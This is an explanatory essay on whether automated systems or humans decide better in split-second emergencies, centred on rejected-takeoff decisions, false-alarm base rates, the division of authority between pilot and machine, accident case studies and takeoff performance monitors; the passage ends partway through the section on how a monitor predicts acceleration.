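# Whether Automated Systems Decide Better Than Humans in Time-Critical Emergencies

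## What an emergency decision is and how to compare two deciders

A time-critical emergency is a dangerous situation in which someone has to choose within seconds and cannot undo the choice. Pilots face such emergencies on the runway and in the air, drivers on the road, and rescuers beside a patient whose heart has stopped. Engineers have built machines that take over part of the choice in all these settings. Some only sound a warning, while others brake the car or pull the aircraft away from the ground without human input. Whether such a machine chooses better than a person depends on what it can sense, how fast it responds, how serious its designers judged each kind of mistake to be, and what "better" means.

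On October 19, 1995, a DC-10 with 257 people aboard was accelerating for takeoff at Vancouver. About two seconds after one of the pilots called "V1", the crew heard a loud bang and felt the airframe shudder. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 120-62* (1994) defines V1 as the highest speed at which a crew can begin to stop and still stay on the runway, and the lowest from which takeoff can safely continue after an engine failure. The captain therefore had to choose between taking an aircraft with an unknown fault into the air and trying to stop it with too little runway left. He chose to stop. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A95H0015*, the nose gear collapsed in soft ground and the aircraft came to rest about 400 feet beyond the declared end of the runway. Six passengers suffered slight injuries in the evacuation. The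 bang had come from an engine stall, a breakdown of the airflow through the engine, and the Board listed the crew's misreading of the bang among the contributing causes.

The captain chose wrongly under the V1 rule, but the rule assumes the crew knows an engine has failed. A bang isn't enough to know that, because a burst tyre, a stalled engine and an engine that has thrown metal through its casing can all begin with the same noise. In Los Angeles in August 1997, the crew of an Airbus A300 felt a vibration, heard a bang and lost the right engine. The *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes a tyre with its tread missing and a piece of what looked like that tread lodged in an engine.

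### Detecting, deciding, acting

Engineers usually split the response to a failure into stages. Curry and Gai (1976), as described in a MITRE review of failure-detection research, used three: detecting the failure, identifying it and correcting it. They noted that a person can go wrong at each stage. On the runway, identifying the fault and choosing a course of action happen together, so the stages can be simplified to detecting, deciding and acting. According to *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), when an engine fails during the takeoff roll, the pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it warrants stopping, and begin to close the throttles.

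Machines save time mostly at the start and end of a decision, because a person needs time to notice the problem and to move a hand to the controls. How much time this saves varies greatly from person to person. The best-measured case is the partly automated car that asks its driver to take back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an earlier analysis in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of slow responders, so a system designed around the average gives many drivers too little time. Some of these drivers were reading or watching videos, which a pilot at takeoff would not be doing, so the averages do not apply to pilots, though pilots' response times may also have a long tail.

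A delay matters only if the safety margin is small. The NTSB describes a British Airways 777 captain who began to stop two seconds after a bang, at about 77 knots, when the takeoff decision speed (V1) was 149 knots. The aircraft stopped 13 seconds later. Near 150 knots, a two-second delay uses about 500 feet of runway, which can be the entire margin.

People sometimes have information that no warning system has yet delivered. In Chicago in October 2016, the right engine of an American Airlines Boeing 767 burst during takeoff at 128 knots. Both pilots heard the bang and felt the aircraft drift to the right, and the captain concluded that it was unsafe to fly. When he pulled the throttles back at 130 knots, the cockpit displayed no warning, according to the NTSB analysis quoted in AeroInside's *American B763 at Chicago on Oct 28th 2016, rejected takeoff*. SKYbrary's *B763, Chicago O'Hare IL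 USA, 2016* records that a major fuel-fed fire followed and that all 170 people aboard got out. A United Airlines crew at Beijing in May 2025 also heard a bang before they saw the engine failure warning, according to RecallCheck's *BOEING 777*.

A machine might have detected the Chicago failure. The aircraft's sensors may have registered something even though the display was blank, and a designer could in principle connect a computer to instruments that measure noise or drift. Designers also delay some warnings to avoid distracting the crew. Inagaki gives the example of a fire bell that stays silent until the aircraft reaches 400 feet, or until 25 seconds after V1. But a machine limited to the ordinary cockpit warnings would have had nothing to act on in Chicago, while the pilots had other evidence. In Vancouver the pilots had much the same kind of evidence, and it misled them.

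### The threshold rule

Neither a pilot nor a computer can wait to be certain of the danger. Simple algebra gives the probability of danger above which acting makes sense.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Suppose that acting when there is no danger costs F (for a false alarm), and that failing to act when the danger is real costs M (for a miss). Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper course when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

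p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm (F = 1 and M = 20), the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Someone who accepts that ratio should be willing to act even when about 19 in 20 such decisions will turn out to be responses to false alarms.

Doctors know this rule from deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The two formulas are the same when M replaces B and F replaces H.

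The medical version shows more clearly than the other that M counts only the harm that acting would have prevented. If stopping the aircraft averts half of the expected harm, M drops from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises to about 9%. Past V1, F grows because the stop itself may put the aircraft off the end of the runway, and M shrinks because a stop that ends there prevents less harm. Both changes raise the threshold. F is not small to begin with. The FAA notes that accidents after a decision to reject a takeoff have sometimes killed several passengers and people on the ground and destroyed the aircraft. Training material follows the same logic. In ICAO's *Takeoff Safety* slides, an unusual noise or a failed tyre is reason enough to stop at low speed, but at high speed the only reasons are an engine failure, a fire, or an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly.

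Waiting for better evidence also leaves less time to respond. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this trade-off for car collision warnings: an earlier warning gives the driver more time, but it is more often unnecessary because the sensor was mistaken or the hazard has since gone away.

In medicine, F and M can depend on the patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease, so two patients with the same test results can rationally choose differently. In an emergency there is no time to ask. The designer of an automatic system sets F and M in advance for every future case. This has the advantage that colleagues and regulators can inspect, dispute and change them, but the values will be the same on a short wet runway as on a long dry one unless the designer allowed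 for the difference. A person sets them tacitly and on the spot. Those values may suit the occasion better, or they may reflect fright, and afterwards it is hard even for that person to tell which. Any threshold for acting implies a ratio of M to F, even if the designer declines to put a number on injuries. A system that acts when the probability of danger reaches 1% treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

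### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a danger occurs once in 100,000 takeoff runs. A detector catches 99% of the real cases and gives a false alarm in only 0.1% of the safe runs. That sounds excellent. Over ten million runs it produces this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Danger real (100 runs) | 99 | 1 |
| No danger (9,999,900 runs) | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

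The detector raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. It is hardly ever wrong about a safe run, but safe runs are so common that even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than there are real cases. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba made the same point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997): because collisions are rare, most alarms will be false even if the warning system is sensitive and gives few false alarms per mile.

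An alarm from this detector means a real danger about 1% of the time, well below the 4.8% at which the threshold rule justifies stopping. Measured in units of F, never stopping causes 2,000 units of harm, from 100 misses at 20 each. Stopping at every alarm causes about 10,000 units from needless stops and 20 from the one remaining miss. With these numbers, connecting a detector that catches 99% of real dangers directly to the brakes is about five times worse than having no detector. Connecting it would be better than having no detector only if false alarms fell below roughly one in 5,000 safe runs, or if a miss were more than about 100 times as bad as a needless stop.

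Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, turned this kind of sum into a test for choosing between a person and a machine. The test requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the loss from each kind of error, and how often the danger occurs. Whichever has the lower expected loss should get the job. The test is simple, but nobody has good values for most of the inputs, especially for the person.

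A second piece of evidence can make a weak alarm more informative. If the pilot also feels a drift that is 50 times as likely with a real failure as without one, and the drift and the alarm have no common cause other than a failure, the probability of a real failure rises from 1% to about a third. This is the strongest argument for keeping a person in the decision, provided there is time to combine the two pieces of evidence.

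However, people do not respond to alarms quite as the rule recommends. *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) describes "probability matching", in which people who know that an alarm is right 20% of the time tend to respond to about one alarm in five. With a threshold of 4.8%, they should respond every time. Designers set alarms to sound early to avoid missing a real emergency, and the resulting false alarms teach people to ignore the system. In Clark and Bustamante's experiment, 40 students flew a simple simulation with either an ordinary alarm or one that also indicated how likely a real fault was. The likelihood alarm made their decisions more accurate, especially when faults were rare.

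People also check a cue when they can. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, had 72 students search blurry pictures for a digit, aided by an imperfect cue. For a small penalty, they could look again for three seconds. Students whose cue gave many false alarms, and who believed they were screening for cancer, took the second look most often. Checking is a sensible way to use an unreliable alarm, but three seconds is longer than Inagaki's pilot has for the entire decision.

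### Who holds the authority

Automated systems differ in how much authority they have over the outcome. An advisory system warns or recommends and leaves the action to a person. Other systems act by themselves, some with a human override and some without. Engineers often use a finer scale of ten levels, which Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 and Inagaki reproduces. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. In an emergency that lasts two seconds, some of these distinctions nearly vanish, because a veto is of little use if it expires before the person can form an opinion.

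Many designers hold that a person must always make the final decision. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) requires that systems always let users override them, and adds that their outputs should not unduly sway users' judgment. For air traffic control, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a procedure in which controllers accept, override or modify a recommendation after weighing the system's recent reliability, their confidence in their own judgment and their workload. That procedure is reasonable for a conflict some minutes away, but a pilot at V1 would probably not have time for it.

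Inagaki argued the opposite, at least for part of the takeoff roll. He modelled an engine failure alert that might be false and a pilot who might misjudge it or hesitate, and calculated the expected loss under different divisions of authority. He concluded that the pilot should decide far below V1, and that the computer should decide just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the choice depends on the circumstances. He also found that leaving the pilot in charge throughout would require a different display. The pilot has to interpret an "Engine failure" message as "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, whereas a display could show "Abort" or "Go" directly. But when he tested this idea with Takae and Moray, people using the better display alone were less accurate than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

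The proof holds for the model. In a real aircraft, how close to V1 the handover should come depends on how often the sensors err and how often pilots freeze, and those rates cannot be derived algebraically. Still, Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) accepted the main lesson that control should go to the machine if a person cannot respond in the available time. They treated it as a correction to the earlier cost test, which had considered only accuracy.

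### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the best-known objection to automating the easy parts of a job in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, plus the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

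People are bad at monitoring. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. People are worse at taking over, because manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks a current picture of its state, which takes time to build. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest spending on training.

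Reliable engines have a similar effect. *Rejected Takeoff (OGHFA SE)*, a training scenario on human factors, notes that many crews will never have an engine failure in their careers. More than forty years after Bainbridge, a review from USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, still lists over-reliance and disengagement among the problems of cockpit automation. Over-reliance means following a system's advice, or doing nothing because it gives no warning, when other evidence shows that the system is wrong.

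For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the investment, although people often cite her as an opponent of automation. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Her example of such fast failures was a nuclear reactor "rather than an aircraft", though an engine failure near V1 leaves the crew only a second or two. For somewhat slower failures, she recommended that operators practise their responses on a realistic simulator until those responses are nearly automatic. She also distinguished processes that operators can simply shut down from those they have to stabilise, such as an aircraft in the air. A takeoff doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the crew can shut the process down only until V1.

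### What "better" means, and what accident records leave out

Calling a machine better than a person can mean that fewer people die overall once it is in service, that it gets a better result than a person would in the same situation, or merely that it makes fewer errors of one kind. A machine can meet one of these standards and fail another. The detector in the table has fewer misses than almost any pilot. It might even do better than pilots in every real emergency and still leave people worse off overall because of what it did on the safe runs. That would be a risk transfer from passengers in faulty aircraft to passengers in sound ones.

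In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett objects to framing the question as human versus machine and asks for teams with shared responsibility. She has a point about design, but comparison is still necessary because a team can do worse than either of its members. The useful comparison is between the person alone, the machine alone, and the person with the machine's advice.

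Accident records are a poor basis for comparing two deciders because investigators open a file when something goes badly wrong. A pilot who hears a bang, judges it correctly and lands safely may leave only a maintenance entry, so the records include human failures but omit many rescues. They also omit accidents that an automated system prevented. Bainbridge noticed a related gap in the figures on designers' errors. People who had collected them were reluctant to publish, partly because some types of error are reported more readily than others.

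Worse, nobody ever sees how the other choice would have turned out. After Vancouver, engineers could take apart the DC-10's engine and establish what had failed, but they couldn't observe what would have happened if the captain had continued the takeoff. Stopping looks plainly right at Chicago, but that judgment also rests on an inference about a takeoff that never happened.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) partly solved it for bail decisions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* If a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, demands cash bail, no one learns how the arrested person would have behaved if released without it. So the researchers gave the judge an algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of hearings. This let them estimate the difference in error rates between hearings with and without the recommendation,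 though not either rate itself, and set limits on how well the algorithm would have done alone. Across some 1,900 hearings, the judge disagreed with the algorithm in about 30% of cases without the recommendation and about 25% with it, but the recommendation did not reduce the judge's errors. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly by demanding bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

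Bail is a slow decision, and the result is not evidence about decisions on a runway. The method would also be hard to apply to takeoffs. If a danger occurs once in 100,000 takeoffs, researchers would need ten million takeoffs to collect 100 real cases, and they would have to withhold a safety system from half of those takeoffs. In a simulator, they can play the same bang to every crew and calculate the outcome of both choices, but the crews are expecting something to go wrong.

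## Rejected takeoffs: how pilots decide and how often they misjudge

A rejected takeoff is one that the crew abandons while the aircraft is still on the runway. It happens about once in 1,800 takeoffs, so a long-haul pilot rejects a takeoff about once in 25 years and a regional jet pilot about once in four. Most rejected takeoffs happen at speeds where stopping is easy. In *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, van Es (2010) found from pilots' reports that about 56% happen below 60 knots and almost 90% below 100 knots. If a tenth happen above 100 knots, a long-haul pilot would make one of these high-speed stops about once in 250 years. Most of what long-haul pilots know about stopping at high speed therefore comes from simulators.

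### V1 and the certified stopping distance

Crews calculate V1 before every takeoff because it depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. The common name "takeoff decision speed" is misleading because the pilot must have decided by then. Van Es explains that certification assumes the engine fails one second before the aircraft reaches V1, giving the pilot one second to recognise the failure. In the flight tests, the pilots close the throttles and apply the brakes at V1. The aircraft's flight manual allows some further time after V1. The accelerate-stop distance is the length of runway used from the start of the roll to the stop, including these allowances.

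Aircraft typically gain 3 to 6 knots per second during the takeoff roll. If an engine fails two knots below V1, the pilot therefore has less than the assumed one second to notice the failure before the aircraft reaches V1. A pilot who needs the full second will hear the V1 call before acting, and should then continue the takeoff. The other pilot makes the call, or an automatic system does on some modern aircraft.

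A stop that begins after V1 can still end on the runway if the runway is longer than the calculation requires. But the certified figures don't cover such a stop, and a pilot at 140 knots has little chance of judging how much spare runway there is.

### What a few seconds cost

A simplified example shows why the allowances matter. Suppose an aircraft is travelling at 140 knots (72 metres per second) and brakes at a steady 3 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 72² / 6 = 864 m.

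If the pilot takes three more seconds to act while the aircraft keeps accelerating at 2 m/s², the aircraft travels another 225 m and reaches 78 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 1,014 m, for a total of 1,239 m, about 375 m more than before. If only the original 864 m of runway was left, the aircraft runs off the end at about 92 knots.

| Delay | Extra distance needed | Speed at the end of the 864 m |
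|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0 knots |
| 1 second | 122 m | 53 knots |
| 2 seconds | 247 m | 75 knots |
| 3 seconds | 375 m | 92 knots |

Each second of delay adds roughly the same stopping distance, but the first adds by far the most to the aircraft's speed at the end of the runway. Steady braking removes the same amount of energy in every metre, and energy depends on the square of the speed, so an aircraft that has used three quarters of its stopping distance is still moving at half its original speed. An aircraft that needs only slightly more runway than it has can therefore still be moving fast when it reaches the end.

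The example leaves out reverse thrust and air resistance, which would shorten the stop, and water on the runway and the time the brakes take to reach full force, which would lengthen it.

### Different rules at different speeds

Manufacturers divide the takeoff roll into low-speed and high-speed parts, usually at 80 or 100 knots. According to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, the dividing speed is usually near the point where the rudder begins to steer the aircraft effectively. One pilot calls the speed and the other has to answer. The exchange also confirms that the two airspeed indicators agree and that the pilot at the controls is conscious.

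Pilots may reject a takeoff for any significant fault below the dividing speed, but for only a few serious ones between that speed and V1. After V1, they may stop only if they have strong reason to believe that the aircraft will not fly.

Burst tyres show why the rule tightens with speed. A burst tyre reduces the aircraft's braking, so the stop takes longer than the crew calculated, and the heat of a high-speed stop can burst more tyres. Airbus therefore recommends continuing the takeoff after a single tyre failure above V1 minus 20 knots if there is no sign of other damage. Between that speed and V1, the crew is still legally allowed to stop, but continuing is usually safer.

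Most modern aircraft also suppress minor warnings during the high-speed part of takeoff, typically from 80 knots until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet. The designers have made part of the stop-or-go decision in advance. They judged that some faults are never worth a high-speed stop, and that a pilot who sees a light come on at 130 knots might stop anyway. In terms of the threshold rule, they removed alarms for which the harm of a needless stop was too great. Van Es writes that crews must treat any warning that still appears in this period as significant. The method depends on the designers sorting the faults correctly, because the crew will not learn of a suppressed one until after takeoff.

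Airlines differ on who may call for a rejected takeoff. At many, either pilot can call for one for certain agreed reasons, but only the captain may carry it out. At others, only the captain may do either. If the first officer is flying, the captain therefore has to take over the controls when there is little time to act. Van Es cites an NTSB study suggesting that this handover causes difficulties and delays.

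### 135 stops that began after V1

In 1989 the FAA and the industry set up a task force on takeoff safety after a series of accidents in which crews had rejected takeoffs they should have continued, or had carried out the rejection poorly. Its work led to the *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*, which Boeing and others released in 1993. Van Es, at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, wanted to know whether the training had worked.

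He searched NLR's worldwide database for accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which a commercial jet or turboprop of at least 5,500 kg began to stop after V1. He found 135, and in about 90% of them the aircraft did not stop on the runway. He then classed each decision to stop as correct, incorrect or unknown, and compared the years before and after the training aid was introduced.

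He reports these results only as percentages, but they fit 63 events in the first period and 72 in the second, which makes it possible to recover the counts:

| Was stopping the correct decision? | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| No | 51% (32) | 44% (32) |
| Yes | 33% (21) | 32% (23) |
| Unknown | 16% (10) | 24% (17) |

Among stops that pilots began after V1 and that ended badly, the share that were wrong barely changed between the two periods. Leaving out the unknown cases, it was 60% in the first period and 58% in the second. With the unknowns included, it fell from 51% to 44%, mostly because unknown cases made up a larger share of the second period. The number of wrong stops was the same in both.

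The rate of these events per takeoff fell by about 25%. Van Es does not attribute the drop to the training, because engines and tyres also became more reliable, maintenance may have improved, and more aircraft had begun to suppress minor warnings. His data cannot separate these causes. If suppressing warnings did contribute, a simple form of automation prevented some accidents by withholding information from pilots.

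Causes other than the engines accounted for 77% of the stops in the first period and 82% in the second. Engine trouble and configuration faults, such as wrongly set flaps or a badly placed load, were still among the most common single causes, followed by wheel and tyre problems. Van Es thinks the non-engine problems are harder to judge. For an engine failure, the pilot has instruments to consult and follows a rule based on comparing the speed with V1, but no such rule covers a violent vibration. In one of his examples, a captain at Frankfurt heard a loud bang just before the aircraft reached its initial climb speed, felt severe shaking and decided that the aircraft was not safe to fly. A tyre had failed. The captain managed to stop on the runway and said afterwards that he had never felt or imagined such vibration in an aircraft.

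Another captain at Frankfurt, in March 1993, had better grounds for alarm. He had seen two buzzards hovering over the runway just before his Boeing 747 swung left with a bang. He believed the birds had damaged both engines on that side, and he stopped from 177 knots, well past V1. He steered the aircraft onto soft ground to avoid the landing-system equipment beyond the runway. In fact, one buzzard had gone into one engine. The captain had considered the bang together with the sighting of the birds, as a good decision-maker should, but the sighting misled him.

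Crews train most for engine failures, but these still produced many errors. They accounted for half of the wrong stops in the first period and 31% in the second, while the share involving wheels and tyres rose from 16% to 25%. Van Es found no good explanation for the changes. With 32 wrong stops in each period, they amount to about six fewer engine cases and three more wheel or tyre cases, so chance may explain them.

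The 44% figure comes from a sample containing only stops after V1 that ended in an accident or a serious incident, so it does not measure how often pilots make the wrong choice. Like other accident records, the sample omits crews who correctly continued and took off safely. It also omits stops that began in time, wrong stops that ended harmlessly on a long runway, and takeoffs that crews continued when they should have stopped. Van Es acknowledges that the classification relied on hindsight; most of the pilots believed at the time that they were right.

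A rough calculation suggests that his sample includes fewer than one in 200 high-speed rejected takeoffs. In his chart, the rate of these events is below 2.5 per ten million takeoffs in both periods. If crews reject one takeoff in 1,800, and a tenth of those stops happen above 100 knots, ten million takeoffs include about 550 high-speed stops. The event rate and the estimate of high-speed stops come from different data sets, so the ratio could be some way off, but it would have to be very wrong for the 44% to represent pilots in general.

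Perhaps more surprisingly, a third of the stops were correct. All of these crews broke the simple version of the V1 rule, but van Es thinks at least 44 of them were right to stop. A computer that blocked every stop after V1 would have prevented the 64 wrong stops as well as those 44 correct ones.

### How long pilots take

van Es also collected evidence on reaction times. The oldest is a Qantas simulator study from 1970, in which pilots flew what they thought was a normal takeoff and an engine failed just before V1. In 86% of the runs somebody called out the problem within two seconds. Getting from the call to the controls took longer. Only 65% of pilots reacted within two seconds of the call, 18% took between two and four seconds, and 17% took more than four.

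So pilots were often slow to act on the call rather than to notice the failure. At one airline more than fifty years ago, some professional pilots responded much more slowly than most, as some drivers do when taking back control of a car.

Harris and Khan, at Cranfield University, asked experienced airline pilots to reject takeoffs at several speeds in a simple Boeing 747 simulator. On average, the pilots responded faster as the aircraft sped up, but their responses slowed again near V1, which was 141 knots. They only had to respond to a call to stop, so they did not spend the extra time spotting a fault. Perhaps they were checking whether it was already too late to stop, which they would not need to do at 60 knots.

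The times van Es gives for five real accidents are similar:

| Accident | From recognition to call | From call to action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 4.0 s |
| 2 | 2.0 s | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 3 | 1.0 s | 3.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 4 | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.8 s |
| 5 | 1.3 s | 0.8 s | 2.1 s |

The totals count from when the crew recognised the problem, so they exclude the time it took to notice it. These examples come from accidents and can't be used to estimate how long the average pilot takes, but they show that the three-second delay in the worked example is realistic. In 11% of the later accidents and incidents, the crew decided before V1 to stop but began stopping too late. An automatic stopping system could remove most of that delay if it had the right evidence.

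### The Boeing simulator study

*A Study of Decision Making and Performance in Rejected Takeoffs* (Roberson and Shontz, 1992) tested 24 Boeing instructor pilots and 24 line pilots from five airlines in a Boeing 737 simulator. The pilots faced eight situations, each requiring a decision near V1. The researchers varied the order of the situations so that practice would not favour any one of them.

According to van Es, the study found that handing control from one pilot to the other affected how well the aircraft stopped, and that the least runway remained when the first officer both called the stop and carried it out. Boeing recommended that the captain do both, and many operating manuals adopted the advice, including some for other manufacturers' aircraft.

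The evidence for that recommendation was thin at first. An experienced Boeing captain played the role of first officer. The first officer called and executed the stop in only six runs, all in one type of aircraft. Boeing later worked with an airline that tested a large group of its own crews, with real first officers, and the results increased Boeing's confidence in the procedure.

The pilots were also expecting trouble, as simulator crews usually are, which probably made them respond faster than they would on a real flight. The design can still compare two procedures fairly, since the pilots are equally alert for both. Van Es suggested adding unannounced failures to routine simulator training and timing the pilots' responses. He also wanted those failures to include burst tyres and other non-engine problems, because airline training usually presented a rejected takeoff as an engine problem.

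### Ypsilanti, 2017: a correct stop after V1

On March 8, 2017, an Ameristar Charters MD-83 with 116 people aboard began its takeoff at Ypsilanti, Michigan. The captain was flying, and a check airman was training him on the type. The check airman called "V1" and, six seconds later, "rotate", the call to raise the nose. The captain pulled back on the control column, but the nose stayed down. He pulled harder, asked what was going on, and said "abort" about 13 seconds after the V1 call. The check airman objected that he should not stop above V1, and the captain replied that the plane wasn't flying.

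The aircraft left the pavement at about 100 knots, crossed 950 feet of grass, broke through the airport fence and stopped on a raised road. One passenger suffered a minor injury.

The cause was a jammed elevator, the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. The aircraft had stood for two days beside a large hangar in high winds. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2019) concludes that turbulence from the hangar had slammed the right elevator up and down until its linkage locked. The wind itself never exceeded the aircraft's design limits. The crew's checks could not reveal the jam because this aircraft's control column moves only small tabs on the elevators, and airflow over the tabs moves the elevators, so the column felt normal at taxiing speed.

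The investigators' reconstruction shows that the captain had little chance of stopping on the runway. To do so, he would have had to begin braking about 5,000 feet into the roll. The aircraft was then doing about 164 knots, well above the V1 of 139 knots, but the runway was long enough to stop from that speed. By that point, however, he had been pulling on the column for only three seconds, and the aircraft had taken about as long to respond on the same crew's previous takeoff. Nothing abnormal had happened yet. He began braking some 800 feet later.

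The NTSB called the decision "timely and appropriate" and listed it among the reasons everyone survived. The captain had met the exception to the V1 rule, because the aircraft would not rotate and so could not fly. Keeping the power on would have taken it off the end of the runway even faster. The NTSB also praised the check airman, who thought the stop was wrong but did not interfere. Opposing actions by the two pilots could have made the overrun much worse.

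Earlier improvements to the ground beyond the runway also helped. Between 2006 and 2009 the airport had removed a taxiway, filled in a ravine up to 30 feet deep, and moved the fence and road about 200 feet, at a total cost of $20 million. In NTSB's *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion* (2019), the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the pilots "did everything right". Their actions would have been just as correct without the improvements, but some passengers might have died.

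An automated system could have had better evidence than the captain, and much sooner. The flight data recorder logged the position of both elevators from the moment the crew powered up the aircraft, more than two hours before takeoff. The left elevator moved in the wind but the right one did not, and the crew had no way to detect this. A program that compared the two might have caught the fault at the gate, when stopping would have carried no risk, but only if its designers had anticipated the possibility. The fault recurred in Texas in 2021, when a related aircraft, an MD-87, also overran the runway and then caught fire after both its elevators had jammed in the same way. The NTSB's *Jammed Flight Control and Failure to Implement Preflight Procedure* attributes that accident partly to a preflight check that had not reached the people who needed it.

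### Louisville, 2025: no warning before V1

UPS flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter bound for Honolulu, took off from Louisville, Kentucky, on November 4, 2025. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes an uneventful takeoff roll until the aircraft raised its nose to lift off. The left engine then tore away, with the pylon that attached it to the wing, and passed over the fuselage in flames. The aircraft climbed to about 30 feet, hit the roof of a warehouse and crashed into an industrial area. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, according to Homendy's (2026) *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*.

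The timing largely explains the crew's decision to continue the takeoff, since the reported signs of trouble came after V1. A transcript of the cockpit recording, reproduced in AVBrief's *NTSB Releases Video of UPS MD-11 Engine Separation*, puts the V1 call at 17:12:58 and the rotation call four seconds later. A high-pitched ringing began three seconds after the rotation call, and a low thump followed 11 seconds after V1. Two seconds later, one of the pilots asked what the problem was. Data from the left engine looked normal until about the same moment, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* of January 2026. The warning bell sounded at nearly the same time as the thump, roughly ten seconds after V1 and about 37 seconds after the crew applied takeoff thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Friday Updates on UPS MD-11 Crash*.

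By then the pilots probably had no choice left. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that the flight lasted 22 seconds, so the wheels left the ground at about the time of the thump. The aircraft was moving at about 184 knots. Even if it had still been rolling and could brake at 3 m/s², it would have needed about 1,500 metres to stop. An automatic system that monitored the engine readings and applied the V1 rule perfectly would also have continued the takeoff, because those readings were normal at V1.

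V1 is calculated for an aircraft that has lost thrust from one engine but can otherwise fly. This aircraft had also lost the engine's mounting, its wing was on fire, and the readings from its tail engine briefly wavered. It is still not known whether any pilot could have kept it in the air. In July, Funk (2026) reported in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* that UPS had said in its submission to the investigation that "the crash was inevitable" after the separation. UPS has an interest in how the investigators divide responsibility. In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10, the model from which the MD-11 was developed, lost its left engine and pylon during rotation at Chicago and still climbed to about 325 feet before it rolled over and crashed. The NTSB planned a performance study to find out why the MD-11 barely climbed. Funk reported that the final report might not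 appear until late 2026 or early 2027.

The people who could have prevented the accident had years to decide. The NTSB traced the separation to fatigue cracks in a bearing that helped hold the pylon to the wing, and found ten earlier failures of such bearings on other aircraft. Boeing had learned of seven. In a 2011 letter, it told airlines that a failed bearing would not endanger a flight, reasoning that if one of the two lugs around it broke, the other would hold. It did not mention that mechanics had already found damaged lugs. UPS read the letter and concluded that it did not need to act.

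## Takeoff monitors that warn the pilot

An aircraft can run out of runway because it accelerates too slowly, even with every engine running and no warning displayed. The crew may have entered too low a weight, a brake may be dragging, or an engine may be producing less power than its gauge shows. Pilots easily miss slow acceleration because they judge it mostly by feel. *Take-Off Performance Monitoring System* (2018), a position paper from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, notes that this feel can differ greatly from one takeoff to the next.

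A takeoff monitor is an advisory system that measures the aircraft's acceleration and warns the crew if it is lower than it should be. The best-known accident involving low acceleration on takeoff happened in January 1982, when an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington National Airport in a snowstorm. Ice had blocked the engines' sensor probes, so the gauges showed more power than the engines were producing. The aircraft barely got airborne, hit a bridge and crashed into the Potomac River, killing 74 of the 79 people aboard. According to Learmount, a journalist at *Flight International*, this crash did more than any other event to make the FAA assign research on takeoff monitors to NASA.

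### How a monitor predicts a takeoff

Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Test of Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Indicates Successful Use* (1994), adapted from the NASA team's own report, describes the method in detail. Before the roll, the program takes in the aircraft's weight and balance, the flap setting, the temperature and air pressure, the wind, the runway length and an estimate of how much the surface resists the wheels. It then calculates the acceleration to expect at each speed:

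a = (T − D − μ(W − L)) / m

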